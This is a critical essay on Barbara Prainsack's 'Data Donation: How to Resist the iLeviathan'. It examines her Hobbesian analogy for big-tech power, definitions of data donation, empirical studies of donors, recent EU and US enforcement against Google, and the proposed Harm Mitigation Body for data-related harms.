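# Barbara Prainsack's essay "Data Donation: How to Resist the iLeviathan"

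## The essay, its setting and the idea of the iLeviathan

Barbara Prainsack is a political scientist who held posts at the University of Vienna and King's College London when she wrote "Data Donation: How to Resist the iLeviathan". The essay was published in 2019 as a chapter of an open-access book. Prainsack defines data donation as a non-commercial transfer of data by a person who demands nothing in return. She asks whether it could do anything about the power of the largest technology companies, chiefly Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple (GAFA). "iLeviathan" is her name for what these companies have become, a ruler to whom people give up some freedom in return for services they feel they can't do without.

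Prainsack defends data donation. She argues that it can help shift power away from the companies, provided that trustworthy institutions run it and protect both the people who give data and the people who use it. Those protections include a public body to support people whom data use has plausibly harmed. She doesn't expect donation to work without these conditions.

*The Ethics of Medical Data Donation* (Krutzinna and Floridi, 2019) grew out of a narrower project, which the Digital Ethics Lab at the Oxford Internet Institute developed and Microsoft Research funded. The book collects papers from two Oxford workshops, held in October 2017 and April 2018, along with some others. The editors objected that people can give blood, organs or tissue fairly easily but find it virtually impossible to give their own medical records. They wanted to fix this first for donation after death, and the book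 ends with an ethical code for it, which they thought others might later extend to living donors.

Prainsack's chapter fits a little oddly into that plan. It comes straight after the editors' introduction, and it is more about political economy than hospital files. Its donors may be alive or dead, and their data may come from a social media account or a digital home assistant. The chapter is also about the excessive power of technology corporations, and Microsoft, one of the largest of them, paid for the book. The label GAFA leaves Microsoft out, but that is no evidence that the money shaped the argument, and Prainsack names the four companies only as examples of the biggest players.

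### Data as a natural resource

The argument starts with the French theorist Jean-François Lyotard, who predicted in 1979 that people would come to produce knowledge in order to sell it, and that the state would lose its privileged position in making and distributing it. Prainsack sees today's data as the outcome. She argues that turning knowledge into data strips away the context that gave it social and political meaning. A blood pressure reading, for example, comes from a particular patient, machine and clinic, and the clinic has its own reasons for measuring, but the number in the database shows none of this. Prainsack draws on scholars such as Lisa Gitelman and Sabina Leonelli, who have studied how people make data and who hold that data are never "raw".

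Prainsack therefore objects to the way companies, journalists and academics often liken data to oil or water, natural resources that somebody has to refine or bottle before anyone can use them. She thinks the comparison helps the companies in three ways. It casts them as the refiners, who seem to have a moral right to the profits because they built the rigs and pipes. It hides the work of the patients, citizens and users from whom the data come, because it presents data as something nature supplies. And because oil is politically neutral, data that resemble oil look like neutral facts, so a company that gathers and analyses them appears to serve society by producing evidence about the world.

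Prainsack then claims that this appearance of public service lets the companies get away with large-scale tax avoidance and questionable uses of data. This step is weaker than the ones before it. She offers no evidence that the metaphor leads to lenient treatment, which lobbying or the popularity of the companies' products might explain just as well. The metaphor can also work against the companies. The writer of her press example, a 2017 leader in The Economist, used the oil comparison to call for a new approach to antitrust rules. Governments that regard oil as a gift of nature often conclude that the public should get most of the money (Norway taxes petroleum profits at 78 per cent), so someone who believed that data were like oil might well want to tax Google more heavily.

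The comparison of data to oil can't account for the hidden work of patients and users, who, unlike an oil field, have interests and do a good deal to produce the data. The rest of the essay depends on this part of the critique, because a donation requires a donor, and data would have no donor if it were simply found, like oil in the ground.

### From market participants to market regulators

Drawing on the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale, Prainsack writes that the largest companies have stopped being market participants and become de facto market regulators. Her source is Pasquale's December 2017 post on the LPE Project blog, *From Territorial to Functional Sovereignty*. Pasquale himself calls these companies "market makers", meaning firms that can exert regulatory control over the terms on which others sell.

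Pasquale's main example is Amazon. Merchants have to sell there because the customers are there, and customers go there because of the merchants, so growth on either side makes Amazon harder to avoid. Amazon also settles disputes between the two, which small claims courts used to do. Pasquale calls this functional sovereignty, because the company governs a function, such as commerce or the letting of rooms, rather than a territory, as a state does. Elected governments have helped companies gain this kind of power. When Amazon invited cities to bid for its second headquarters, Chicago offered to let the company keep $1.32 billion of its own workers' income taxes.

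Pasquale's account fits best where a company owns a marketplace, as with Amazon's shop and the app stores of Apple and Google. It fits Facebook less well, since most of its users aren't selling anything. Pasquale is also more careful than Prainsack, who treats the companies as sovereigns already. In a paper for the Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, a German think tank close to the Social Democrats, he warned that the platforms will be the de facto sovereigns of this century if governments leave them unchecked, and he thought that regulation or a break-up could still turn them to good use.

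### Two versions of the bargain

Prainsack's coinage "iLeviathan" refers to *Leviathan*, which the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes published in 1651 after living through the English Civil War. Hobbes asked what life would be like without government. He thought everyone would have a right to whatever they judged necessary for staying alive, so nobody would be safe. He describes the way out as an agreement in which each person gives up the right to govern himself to one man or one assembly, on condition that all the others do the same. In return, they get peace and defence.

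Prainsack describes the same kind of bargain with a different reward. People submit some of their natural freedoms to the companies and receive other things that they consider essential: ways to communicate across time and space, buy goods faster and more conveniently, and use their time more effectively. She adds that for many people saving time is a condition of holding down a job or two and running a family. Because people need what the companies offer, this bargain is much harder to turn down than one that offered only luxuries.

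The chapter does not specify which freedoms the companies receive. Prainsack identified them in *Logged out*, an article published in *Big Data & Society* in February 2019. She writes there that people trade away the freedom to control what others record about their bodies and lives, and that public services increasingly require this trade.

The journal version is better. Natural freedom in Hobbes is the right to do anything one thinks survival requires, and nobody gives that up by opening an email account. Users do lose control over the record of their own bodies and lives. The remark about public services matters even more because it changes the nature of the bargain. When a public authority sends people to a company's platform, the state is handing its own subjects over to the company, and it is hard to say that they chose their loss.

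### How far the comparison with Hobbes holds

The analogy is inexact in several ways. Hobbes's subjects make their covenant with one another, "every man with every man", whereas each user accepts a company's terms individually. Hobbes also insisted on a single sovereign with undivided powers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, he expected that separate bodies holding different parts of sovereign power would disagree, and that paralysis or civil war might follow. Users deal with several companies, some of which compete.

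Google also lacks a sovereign's power to use force. Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are but words. Google can close an account or move a shop to the tenth page of its search results, but it can't put anybody in prison, and it has to go to a state's courts to enforce a contract. Its users remain subject to that state as well, and they can leave Google, at least in principle.

Hobbes offers a partial repair, which Prainsack doesn't take up. He thought a ruler could also gain sovereignty "by acquisition", when people threatened by a conqueror promise obedience in exchange for protection, and he held this to be as legitimate as a founding covenant. Someone who clicks "accept" looks much more like the conquered than like a founder of a commonwealth, because the power already exists and its terms can't be negotiated. The repair is only partial because the user, unlike the conquered,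 doesn't agree out of fear for their life.

A stronger reply on Prainsack's behalf is that some companies are hard to leave. Anyone who dislikes a shop can go to another. But when a doctor's practice takes bookings only through a company's service, or a school deals with parents only through one, leaving the company means losing touch with the doctor or the school. What people lose by leaving then has very little to do with how good the company's product is. No law forbids living without the service, but that doesn't help a parent who needs to know whether the school is open tomorrow.

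Taylor (2021), in *Public Actors Without Public Values*, describes a much harsher case of the same thing. The South African government hired a firm, Cash Paymaster Services, to pay out welfare grants digitally. The firm used the data it gathered to create a private market, in which sister companies sold things to the recipients and took the money directly out of their welfare accounts. A court case showed that the firm had engaged in corrupt practices, but it kept the contract because ending it would have interrupted the grants, so the recipients couldn't leave and the state couldn't either for a while. Taylor also gives an example involving GAFA companies. Google and Apple together control almost all smartphone operating systems, so governments that wanted contact-tracing apps during the Covid-19 pandemic had little choice but to turn to them.

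Taylor, who works at Tilburg University, accepts that technology firms don't usually claim the power to coerce, and concludes that theories which tie legitimacy to coercion may be unsuited to judging them. She asks what entitles a private firm to act on a whole population. A government that does so has to answer to voters, courts and auditors, but a firm can often plead commercial confidentiality. She proposes to treat this as a problem of domination, which means subjection to someone else's arbitrary power and doesn't require physical force.

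She also responds to the objection that billions of people use these services willingly. Following the philosopher Jean Hampton, Taylor distinguishes people who cooperate with an authority because they see no reasonable alternative from those who think it justified. Research in the United States by Nora Draper and Joseph Turow found that many users were resigned, believing that nothing they could do would make any difference. If so, the fact that many people use these services is poor evidence that they consent.

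Hobbes's test of legitimacy doesn't support Prainsack's call for resistance. For Hobbes, a ruler is legitimate as long as it effectively protects those who have agreed to obey. If convenience replaces protection, the companies behind the iLeviathan pass this test, because the parcels arrive and the messages go through. Hobbes also told subjects not to rebel, a conclusion Prainsack rejects even though she adopts his bargain. She is entitled to do that, but her case against the companies then has to rest on another standard of legitimacy, and Taylor's is a good candidate.

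Other writers have compared Hobbes's sovereign with algorithms instead of companies. *Dissecting the Algorithmic Leviathan* argues that *algorithmic governance*, the steering of people's behaviour by automated systems, resembles Leviathan because both remove contestation, the open dispute over how people should live together. *Erasing Agonism* (2026) argues that algorithmic governance suppresses contestation even more than Hobbes's scheme does. The iLeviathan could be worse than the original in this one respect, because a subject at least knows what the sovereign has commanded, whereas a merchant may never find out that an algorithm has pushed her shop down the rankings, and so may never learn that there was anything to object to.

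"Sovereign" is therefore too strong a word for the companies, but the objections do little to weaken the idea of a bargain that people can't easily refuse. Prainsack's case for data donation depends only on that idea, so it would still hold if Google were only a very large firm that people would find very hard to leave.

### What regulators and courts have done since 2018

Another of Prainsack's premises was that the law was failing. Writing in 2018, she called antitrust rules toothless against multinational technology companies and said that data protection sanctions went unenforced or stayed below the companies' pain threshold. The charge of non-enforcement is now hard to sustain. Ireland's regulator fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €1.2 billion in May 2023 under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Under the newer Digital Markets Act, which sets rules of conduct for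 the largest platforms, the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025. On 23 July 2026 it fined Google €890 million for favouring its own search results and restricting developers on its Play Store, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*. Rao (2026), in *Google is facing a $1 billion fine over Play Store and Search*, added that Google had 60 days to comply or risk periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of global revenue, although The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026) described further fines as unlikely, given its progress. Prainsack's point about the pain threshold holds up better, since Google's parent, Alphabet, took in about $350 billion in 2024 and a fine of about $1 billion is roughly one day's revenue. On antitrust, the American record supports her more than the European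 one does. A federal court found in April 2025 that Google held an illegal monopoly in advertising technology, and the Justice Department and 17 states asked for the sale of its ad exchange and its ad server for publishers. On 2 September 2026 the judge ordered changes to the business but no break-up, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026); a sale, in the words quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*, was "neither realistic nor needed". The Commission had fined Google €2.95 billion over the same conduct and had said that only selling part of the business would fix it, as Constantin (2026) noted in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, judged that this ruling and the earlier one on Google Search together change very little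 for Google's monopolies. It is now unfair to call the rules toothless, but none of these decisions made a company sell a business.

### Individual control and collective control

If the law closes only part of the gap, people will look for other ways to close it, and in *Logged out* Prainsack sorts the proposals into two groups. The first would give individuals more control over their own data. One example she cites in the chapter is dynamic consent, a digital interface through which participants in medical research can review and change their permissions over time. The second group seeks collective control through shared rules, oversight and ownership. It includes her own work with the medical ethicist Alena Buyx on solidarity, as well as data commons, which are pools of data that a community governs together.

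Individual control appeals to anyone who dislikes other people deciding for them, but it leaves each user to deal with the company alone. A parent with a better consent form still needs to reach the school, and will presumably tick the box. Taylor also points out that companies infer many of the data that affect people most, and individual rights don't cover data that a person never handed over and may not know about. Collective control copes better with both problems because a parliament or a school authority can set terms that no parent could get alone, though people who dislike the shared decision have to live with it.

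The line between the families isn't sharp. Prainsack cites the health data cooperatives of the Swiss biologist Ernst Hafen as an attempt to give people more control over their own data. But as Krutzinna and Floridi describe Hafen's proposal, citizens own the cooperative and control it democratically, which sounds at least as collective as individual.

Prainsack hopes that data donation can serve both individual autonomy and collective ends. Donors express their autonomy by deciding for themselves what should become of their data, instead of leaving that to "the system", and they also commit the data to public value and collective control. But Prainsack thinks that keeping individual control after donating would undermine the whole idea of donation. Donors therefore exercise their autonomy in a single decision, and from then on they depend on the institution that holds the data.

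## What it means to donate data

Prainsack bases her definition of data donation on legal definitions of donation, in which the owner of a thing transfers it to somebody else without regard to what she will get in return. The transfer is non-commercial in that it is not motivated by profit, although the thing itself may be worth a lot of money. A patient donates her scans if she lets a university study them, but not if she exchanges them for a discount on her insurance.

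Prainsack's definition doesn't make clear whose profit motive counts. Patrik Hummel, Matthias Braun and Peter Dabrock, who wrote another chapter of the same book, describe how the genetic testing company 23andMe invited customers to become "part of something bigger" by allowing research on their data, while patenting things it learned from them. If only the giver's motive matters, these customers made a donation, because they wanted no profit themselves, even though the company did. Prainsack's emphasis on public value suggests she would disagree.

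A donation also needs a recipient. Prainsack points out that intending to give isn't enough, because the recipient may distrust the giver's motives or be unable to accept. Someone without a bank account can't easily take a gift of money, and a patient too ill for surgery can't take a kidney. Similarly, a university that can't store medical records securely is in no position to accept them.

Prainsack objects to the term "data sharing" because people use it for anything from opening their medical records to disease researchers to buying a DNA test online. A regulator writing rules for "sharing" would have to cover both gifts to science and retail purchases. "Sharing" also implies joint use, as when two people share a car or a flat, which is impossible when one of them has died. "Donation" is therefore clearly the better word for data that people leave to research after death. Prainsack extends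 it to the living mainly because it is more precise.

### Relationality, indirect reciprocity and multiplicity

Prainsack uses "relationality" to mean that nobody can understand or judge a donation apart from the people, institutions and tools around it. Suppose a woman gives her genome to a biobank, a store of biological samples and data for research. Researchers may discover a serious but treatable condition that her sister probably has too. Hummel, Braun and Dabrock point out that a kidney donor bears nearly all the burden herself, whereas someone who publishes her genome also reveals something about her children. This complicates the idea of donation as an expression of the donor's autonomy, because the sister and the children did not make the decision.

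Indirect reciprocity means that donors get nothing back for the particular gift but belong to a group that will help them when they need it. For Prainsack this group is usually the population of a country, and her examples of help are health insurance that doesn't depend on ability to pay and progressive taxes that fund support for the poor. If a patient gives her records to research in a country where she could later go without treatment because she can't afford it, she is giving to a group that may not help her. Donors should be able to count on help, but this doesn't mean they demand something for their data, since the insurance also covers people who never donated and nobody withholds data until it pays out.

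Multiplicity is a property of digital data, not of donation as such. A file can be in several places at once, several people can copy and use it independently, and it tends to leave traces even after someone "deletes" it. A donor can give the same step counts to ten universities and still look at them on her phone, whereas money she gives to an art school can't also go to disaster relief.

Economists would call such a good non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. Prainsack avoids the term because other people's use can change what data are worth. Her examples are search algorithms and information about company mergers that is likely to move share prices. A trader who alone knows about a merger can make a lot of money from it, but once everybody knows, the same information is worth almost nothing, even though the data haven't changed. The distinction matters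 more for companies whose advantage comes from knowing what their competitors don't than for medical research, where one team's study of a scan doesn't usually make the scan less useful to another team.

### Can a donor give away exclusive rights?

Someone who donates a coat gives up every right to it. Prainsack argues that whether anyone can do this with data depends on whether data can be property. She associates the view that data can be property with the United States. Property in this sense is a bundle of rights to use a thing, use it exclusively, earn income from it, transfer it and destroy it. In the European tradition, personal data are inalienable. Human rights such as privacy protect them, and they aren't supposed to have a price. A European donor can let others use her data, but she can't transfer an exclusive right to them because she never had one.

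Prainsack acknowledges that she is drawing the contrast in very broad terms, and Americans don't have a general right of ownership over data about them. One argument against ownership applies in both the United States and Europe. According to *From industrial to digital citizenship*, many legal scholars think that data can't be owned because possessing them doesn't stop others from using them, and that the law should therefore deal with access instead.

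A complete transfer of data is hard to carry out even where the law allows it. Prainsack imagines a person who gives the data in her digital home assistant to a university for its exclusive use. She would have to make sure that she could no longer access the data, and that neither her heirs nor anyone else with her password could after her death. Prainsack doubts that this is enforceable or desirable. She doesn't mention that the company that runs the assistant may well have the recordings too. Unless the company deletes them, the university's use isn't exclusive.

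The European position creates a problem for the essay's idea of donation, which rules out individual control after the gift. Prainsack says that in Europe a donation amounts to consent to some specific uses. But people who consent to the use of their personal data under the GDPR can withdraw that consent at any time, according to university staff guidance such as Leiden's *Informed consent*, so donors keep quite a lot of control.

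The right to withdraw softens this problem, since it lets a donor stop the use of her data but not direct it, and withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses unlawful. Researchers can also sometimes rely on a legal ground other than consent, though it is then less clear that anyone has donated anything. The problem largely disappears for the dead, whose data the GDPR doesn't cover. Prainsack's strict idea of donation therefore best fits the case the book began with, people who leave their medical records to research when they die.

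### Donation as a loan

Hummel, Braun and Dabrock take the opposite view and let the donor keep control. Their chapter treats the individual as sovereign over her own data, whereas Prainsack uses the language of sovereignty for the companies. They distinguish a negative side of this authority, the power to keep others out, from a positive side, which people exercise by entering into relations with others, including by donating data. A person who gives her health data to research can express solidarity, do some good and take part in science. Someone who only guards her privacy misses these opportunities.

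So far this is close to Prainsack's view. But sovereignty over data means control over where they go and who uses them, and donating data means giving up that control. A donor who agrees to almost any future use no longer knows what she is giving or to whom, but if she can adjust her permissions whenever she likes, she hasn't really given anything away. Hummel and his co-authors conclude that a data donation is best understood as a loan, which the lender may take back or change on request.

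The loan model fits European law much better than Prainsack's version, but it has trouble with multiplicity. Someone who returns a borrowed book no longer has it, while borrowed data may survive in backups, merged datasets and published results. The lender can at most stop new uses. I don't think either picture is quite right, because a donor doesn't give up her data as she would a coat, but she can't fully take them back either.

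### How donation is supposed to weaken the companies

Prainsack never sets out in full how giving data to a hospital or university would reduce the power of Google. A fair reconstruction has five steps:

1. Prainsack argues that companies hold moral and political rights over data which should belong to the people the data are about.
2. Donors, as she sees it, commit their data to public value and collective control instead.
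3. The argument then needs an assumption that she leaves unstated, namely that companies are powerful partly because they have data that nobody else can use.
4. It also needs public institutions to be able to do something useful with donated data that they couldn't do without the companies before.
5. Prainsack concludes that donation can help to change the political economy of data for the better, provided that the institutions in charge are trustworthy.

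The obvious objection follows from Prainsack's own account of multiplicity. A user who donates her search history to a university takes nothing away from Google, which still has the data and can sell the same advertisements.

The best reply is that the donation ends Google's exclusive hold. Prainsack's point about mergers supports this by showing that data can lose value to one holder when others get them. Keusch, Struminskaya and colleagues (2025) also offer some support in *Data Donation as a Method to Measure Physical Activity in Older Adults*, noting that platforms have increasingly restricted the technical interfaces through which researchers used to collect data, and that donation is a way around this. Users ask the company for a copy of their own data, which the GDPR entitles them to, and pass it on. A company therefore can't prevent research into its effects on teenagers simply by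 refusing to work with scientists.

Platforms can still make the work difficult. Hase, Ausloos and colleagues (2024), in *Fulfilling data access obligations*, identified 14 main challenges for such studies and traced most of them to platforms that don't comply with the law. *How Much Data Should I Request?* (2026) reports that more participants drop out when researchers ask for longer periods of Facebook and Instagram data, largely because the platforms take longer to deliver the files. In NordMedia Network's *Novel Methodological Approach Combines Data Donation and Surveys*, a researcher considers donation workable for a whole national population but says that gaps in the files limited what the team could investigate. Platforms therefore decide what the public copy contains, unless a regulator intervenes.

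A public copy can also help the companies. In the blog post *Jumping to exclusions?*, Prainsack (2019) warned that when nobody can be excluded from a resource, the already powerful are likely to make the best use of it. Google has more servers and engineers than any university hospital, so freely available donated records might be more useful to Google than to the hospital. The reply therefore works only if the institution holding the data can refuse some users.

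Not all corporate power comes from data. A parent whose child's school communicates only through one company's service can donate every message she has sent and will still need the service. Donation can weaken companies' control over knowledge, including knowledge about the companies themselves. That is a real gain, but it does very little for people who can't leave a service, so it is much smaller than the essay's title suggests.

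### Who donates, and what donors understand

Any such gain also depends on how many people donate and who they are. Keusch and colleagues studied this in a panel recruited at random from the Dutch population register. In early 2024, 2,086 members aged 50 or over completed a web survey. Those with a suitable smartphone were asked to donate records of their daily steps or distance travelled and offered €5 for a successful donation.

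| Stage | People | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the survey | 2,086 | 100% |
| Owned a suitable phone | 1,889 | 91% |
| Were willing to donate | 606 | 29% |
| Started the donation | 354 | 17% |
| Donated successfully | 256 | 12% |

More than half of the people willing to donate never got their data to the researchers, which lends some support to Prainsack's remark that a donation is complete only when it is received. The instructions had 9 steps for Apple's health app, 11 for Google's location history and 17 for Samsung's health app. Among iPhone owners, about 36 per cent of those aged 50 to 54 donated, compared with 3 per cent of those aged 80 or over. The most common reason for refusing was an expectation of technical difficulties (27 per cent), followed by a wish to protect privacy (21 per cent) and doubt that the data would be useful (20 per cent).

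The donors were healthier, better educated and better paid than the sample as a whole. This is a problem for indirect reciprocity, because the people most likely to need the group's help are underrepresented in the data, so research based on donations may serve them worst.

One result is more encouraging for Prainsack. Among people who said they were willing to donate, those with more trust in government and research organisations were more likely to start the donation process, and those with more trust in technology companies were less likely to. This is roughly what one would expect if some people see donation as a way to side with public institutions against the companies, although the survey had no question about this.

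Donors may not understand what they are doing. For *Meaningful informed consent?*, Groot Kormelink, Houwing and colleagues (2025) asked twenty people to think aloud as they donated data from platforms such as YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, and then interviewed them. The software showed participants charts of their own data and let them search the data and delete anything they didn't want to share. Most of them misunderstood or overlooked that option. They also took the charts for objective pictures of their media use, even when the data were incomplete or contradicted what they believed. A sample of twenty is too small to show how common such mistakes are, but these participants treated even data about their own lives as neutral facts, just as Prainsack fears.

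Better design may help inform donors. *Beyond data transactions* followed 22 people who donated their Google Assistant speech records, a case close to Prainsack's home-assistant example, and concluded that donors can be adequately informed if they come to understand the data gradually.

All 22 did donate, however, so *Beyond data transactions* (2025) offers little evidence about people who look at their data and decide against donating. There may be many of them. In *Me Among Us* (2026), students explored their own calendar data before they decided, and 37.5 per cent declined to donate. Keusch and colleagues showed a random half of their respondents an example of the data they would be giving, which lowered willingness to donate by about 5 percentage points. If informing people properly reduces donations, anyone who takes consent seriously will have to accept smaller datasets.

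### What became of the word

Three years after the essay, Prainsack had become less sure of its central term, "donation". In *Data Solidarity*, a white paper on how societies should govern data, Prainsack, El-Sayed and colleagues (2022) still find the term clearly right for data that people leave behind at death. For the living, they call it "more contentious", and especially confusing when people can still access what they give. Their example is a person who lets researchers use her mood diary and keeps writing in it. They also rename multiplicity "simultaneity" without changing its meaning.

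The essay had already acknowledged that living donors keep their data, and it made the same comparison with shared cars and flats, so this change did not depend on new facts. In 2019 Prainsack thought the vagueness of "sharing" was the bigger problem. The white paper, which Prainsack wrote with four others, repeats the complaint about "sharing" but no longer recommends "donation" instead. The doubt is more about the word than the practice, since Prainsack and colleagues still regard most data donations as acts of solidarity.

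Other researchers still use the word "donation" but define it differently. *Data Donations* (Schnurr, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) defines a data donation as a voluntary disclosure by individuals of data about themselves, with informed consent and for the common good. "Disclosure" avoids the difficulty with the mood diary, because a person can disclose something and still have it. The definition is also broad enough that filling in a survey can count. Schnurr and colleagues equate multiplicity with non-rivalry, which Prainsack had refused to do.

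Schnurr and colleagues disagree with Prainsack most clearly about money. They allow donors to accept payment, as some blood donors do, as long as the purpose remains the common good. On this view, the Dutch participants who got €5 were clearly donors, whereas Prainsack would have to ask whether they gave their data for the money. She has a political reason to be strict. In *Jumping to exclusions?* she argued that paying for data would tempt people who need money to sell their privacy, and would help those who want each person to deal with the companies on their own.

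Schnurr and colleagues also accept private companies as recipients if they use the data for the common good and not for commercial gain. Google could then pay people for their data and call it a donation, and somebody would have to check how it used the data. Schnurr and colleagues themselves warn that commercially motivated organisations may falsely claim to serve the common good.

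## The safeguards the argument depends on

Prainsack's case for donation depends on trustworthy institutions, but she doesn't define "trustworthy". This is a gap because an institution can win people's trust without deserving it. A hospital with a good reputation may keep its records on a badly secured server, and its donors probably wouldn't know. Prainsack instead offers safeguards, which range from courtesies that a single biobank could soon adopt to arrangements that only a state could make.

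### What the institution owes donors

The smallest duties follow from relationality, the idea that data stay connected to the people they came from. Prainsack wants institutions to recognise the work donors have put into a dataset, for example by naming them on a website or in publications if they agree. Donors should be able to keep access to their own data, and they and the people close to them could sign up for updates on the findings.

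Access is easy to provide, but naming donors is trickier. A list of people who gave data to an HIV study reveals something about their health, and if the study is about an inherited disease, the list also reveals something about relatives who did not consent.

Prainsack also wants institutions to consider telling donors or their families when the data reveal a serious but treatable illness. The paperwork would record whether donors want such news. In a footnote, she adds that even if donors had refused all contact with themselves or their family, the law should let clinicians overrule them when they feel that silence would put the donor or a relative in serious danger.

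This is probably the most contestable proposal in the essay, and the essay offers very little argument for it. Many people believe in a right not to know. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine protects that right, though it lets national law make exceptions in the patient's interest. The case for overruling the donor is strong where relatives are concerned. If a woman gives her genome to a biobank, her sister never asked not to be told, and could die of a treatable condition that they share. The case is much weaker for the donor herself, who considered the question and chose not to know. The footnote treats the two cases alike. It would be better to let clinicians overrule a donor only for the sake of someone else, although a sister who gets a warning may well guess where it came from. Either way, the form would have to mention the exception, or it would mislead donors.

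### The wider system of support

Indirect reciprocity requires much more, because it relies on health insurance and progressive taxes, which no hospital can supply. Prainsack is also unclear about how strict this requirement is. At one point she writes that such a system would surround donation "in the best of all worlds", but in her conclusion she writes that indirect reciprocity mandates it.

On the strict reading, American researchers would have to turn donors away until everyone in the United States has health coverage. Uninsured patients would gain nothing, and medical researchers would know even less about them than they do now. The softer reading is more sensible, but it leaves donors in countries with weak welfare systems without the help that was supposed to make donation fair. They would need a narrower protection against the risks of giving data, such as the one Prainsack proposes.

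### From a fund to a public body

The proposal is older than the essay. Prainsack and Alena Buyx traced it to a report they wrote in 2011 and developed it in several later works. In *Thinking ethical and regulatory frameworks in medicine from the perspective of solidarity*, Prainsack and Buyx (2016) argued that nobody can assess all the risks of data use in advance, because harm depends on how people use data and hardly at all on the type of data. A postcode, for example, is harmless until somebody uses it to identify patients who are expensive to treat. They therefore wanted to make data use in the public interest easier and to set up harm mitigation funds for people harmed by data use. An institution, a region or a country could have its own fund, which could help people even when nobody had broken a rule.

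The legal scholar Aisling McMahon then joined Buyx and Prainsack to work out the details in *Big Data Governance Needs More Collective Responsibility* (McMahon, Buyx and Prainsack 2019, in print 2020). The paper turns the fund into a national Harm Mitigation Body that also keeps a record of the harms people report. The 2016 article listed "mechanisms of compensation" among the policies of a fund, but in the later paper and the essay the payments are explicitly support, not compensation.

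McMahon and colleagues open with two invented cases. Mustafa browses expensive coffee machines that he can't yet afford. On a plane he learns that a friend paid less than half as much for the same flight, and he concludes that the airline assumed he was rich. The airline sends a lukewarm apology that mentions personalised pricing, which is lawful. Paula miscarries five months into a pregnancy, and for months afterwards shops send her advertisements congratulating her on her baby's milestones. She suspects that one of her doctors passed on her details. Somebody must have broken the law, but she can't prove who.

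The two cases illustrate different gaps in legal remedies. Mustafa has no remedy because nobody broke the law, while Paula has none because data can exist in many copies that nobody can trace.

### Paula's petition

Paula would first write a simple letter describing what happened and why she thinks data use had something to do with it. An investigative panel would check whether her case might meet three requirements, ask her for more evidence, such as medical reports, and then decide.

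1. The harm must be significant, either to a reasonable person in her position or in a way that the data user could have foreseen. Distress after a miscarriage clearly qualifies.
2. The harm must be undue, which depends on whether a fair legal requirement justifies it. No law requires shops to congratulate Paula.
3. The connection with data use must be plausible. Paula doesn't have to show that a doctor leaked her details. It is enough that the advertisements could have resulted from one or more uses of data, whether these began in a clinic, a pharmacy or her own search history.

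If the panel accepts Paula's petition, it can tell the shops and policymakers what went wrong and how to prevent it, for instance by giving people an easy way to stop such advertisements. It can also explain to Paula what will change and apologise to her on behalf of the data users. Prainsack attaches a lot of weight to acknowledgement and cites research on how people recover from harm. Much of that research is about war and genocide, so it applies only loosely to unwanted advertisements, but Paula's partner did ask the companies for answers and got none.

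The body can also pay her. In the essay, money is a last resort for people who have suffered significant financial harm and have no other source of support. Paula's harm is mostly grief, so she would probably get an apology but no money. The longer paper by McMahon and colleagues is more generous and suits Paula better. They also recognise psychological harm and let the panel combine any of its responses, with larger payments for more serious harm.

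Mustafa might not meet the first requirement, as McMahon and colleagues concede that his harm could seem very minor. He could still fill in a feedback form for people who want no support, and if thousands of passengers did the same, the body would have evidence of a pattern to show regulators. A stronger example of lawful harm is a real case they mention from Massachusetts, where a man's driving licence was suspended because facial recognition software confused him with another driver. He got it back 11 days later, after a hearing, but a court rejected his claim for damages.

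One of their examples of harm that may not be undue is troubling. Someone who signs up to a web service fully aware that it falls short of good data practice might get no support if the service broke no law. But Prainsack's complaint about the iLeviathan is that people can't easily refuse such services. A parent who knows that the school's messaging service is careless with data, but joins because the school uses nothing else, shouldn't lose support because they knew.

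### Who runs it and who pays

Each national body would be an independent arm of the country's data protection authority. A steering committee of legal experts, data protection experts and lay members would set public criteria for decisions, and people could appeal against a refusal. McMahon and colleagues leave the criteria open at first because nobody yet knows what kinds of harm will arise, and they rely on transparency to hold the panels accountable. Only individuals, not companies, could apply to begin with. They would have no fixed deadline but would have to justify a long delay.

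The Harm Mitigation Body is modelled partly on the British Motor Insurers' Bureau, which supports people injured by uninsured or untraceable drivers. The bureau requires a driver to have been at fault, but a Harm Mitigation Body wouldn't require fault. Its task would also be harder, because someone who fails to get a job may never know whether data had anything to do with it, whereas nobody doubts that a car was involved in a hit-and-run.

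The paper describes the funding in two ways. In one passage, every data controller established in the country pays in a share of its profits or, if it is a non-profit, of its funding. Later, taxes pay for the national bodies, on the understanding that companies contribute through their taxes. But Prainsack accuses these companies of large-scale tax avoidance. If she is right, ordinary taxpayers would pay for much of the harm that Google causes.

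A levy is better, but people would apply in the country where they live, while companies would pay where they are established. Several of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish body could collect a lot of money while the Portuguese body received petitions it couldn't afford to grant. McMahon and colleagues foresee such imbalances and suggest that countries share the costs, using EU law within Europe.

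### What European courts already offer

Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation for material or non-material damage caused by an infringement. It differs from the proposed body in most respects that matter to a claimant.

| | Article 82 of the GDPR | Harm Mitigation Body |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of law | Necessary | Not necessary |
| Link to the harm | The infringement caused it | Data use plausibly caused it |
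| Who pays | The organisation responsible | A common fund |
| Amount | Compensation for the damage | Support, perhaps 60 per cent of losses at first |

McMahon and colleagues worried that courts would read "non-material damage" narrowly. The EU Court of Justice has since read it fairly broadly. In September 2025 it ruled that worry and anger can count as damage, in the case of a job applicant whose failed salary negotiations a German bank had disclosed to someone else in his industry (heise online, *Job application data breach*). In March 2026, in *Brillen Rottler*, it added that damage can in principle include losing control over one's data or not knowing whether somebody has processed them (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). Claimants still have to prove that they suffered damage. Wery (2026) stresses in *Violation du RGPD* that an infringement alone doesn't entitle them to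 compensation.

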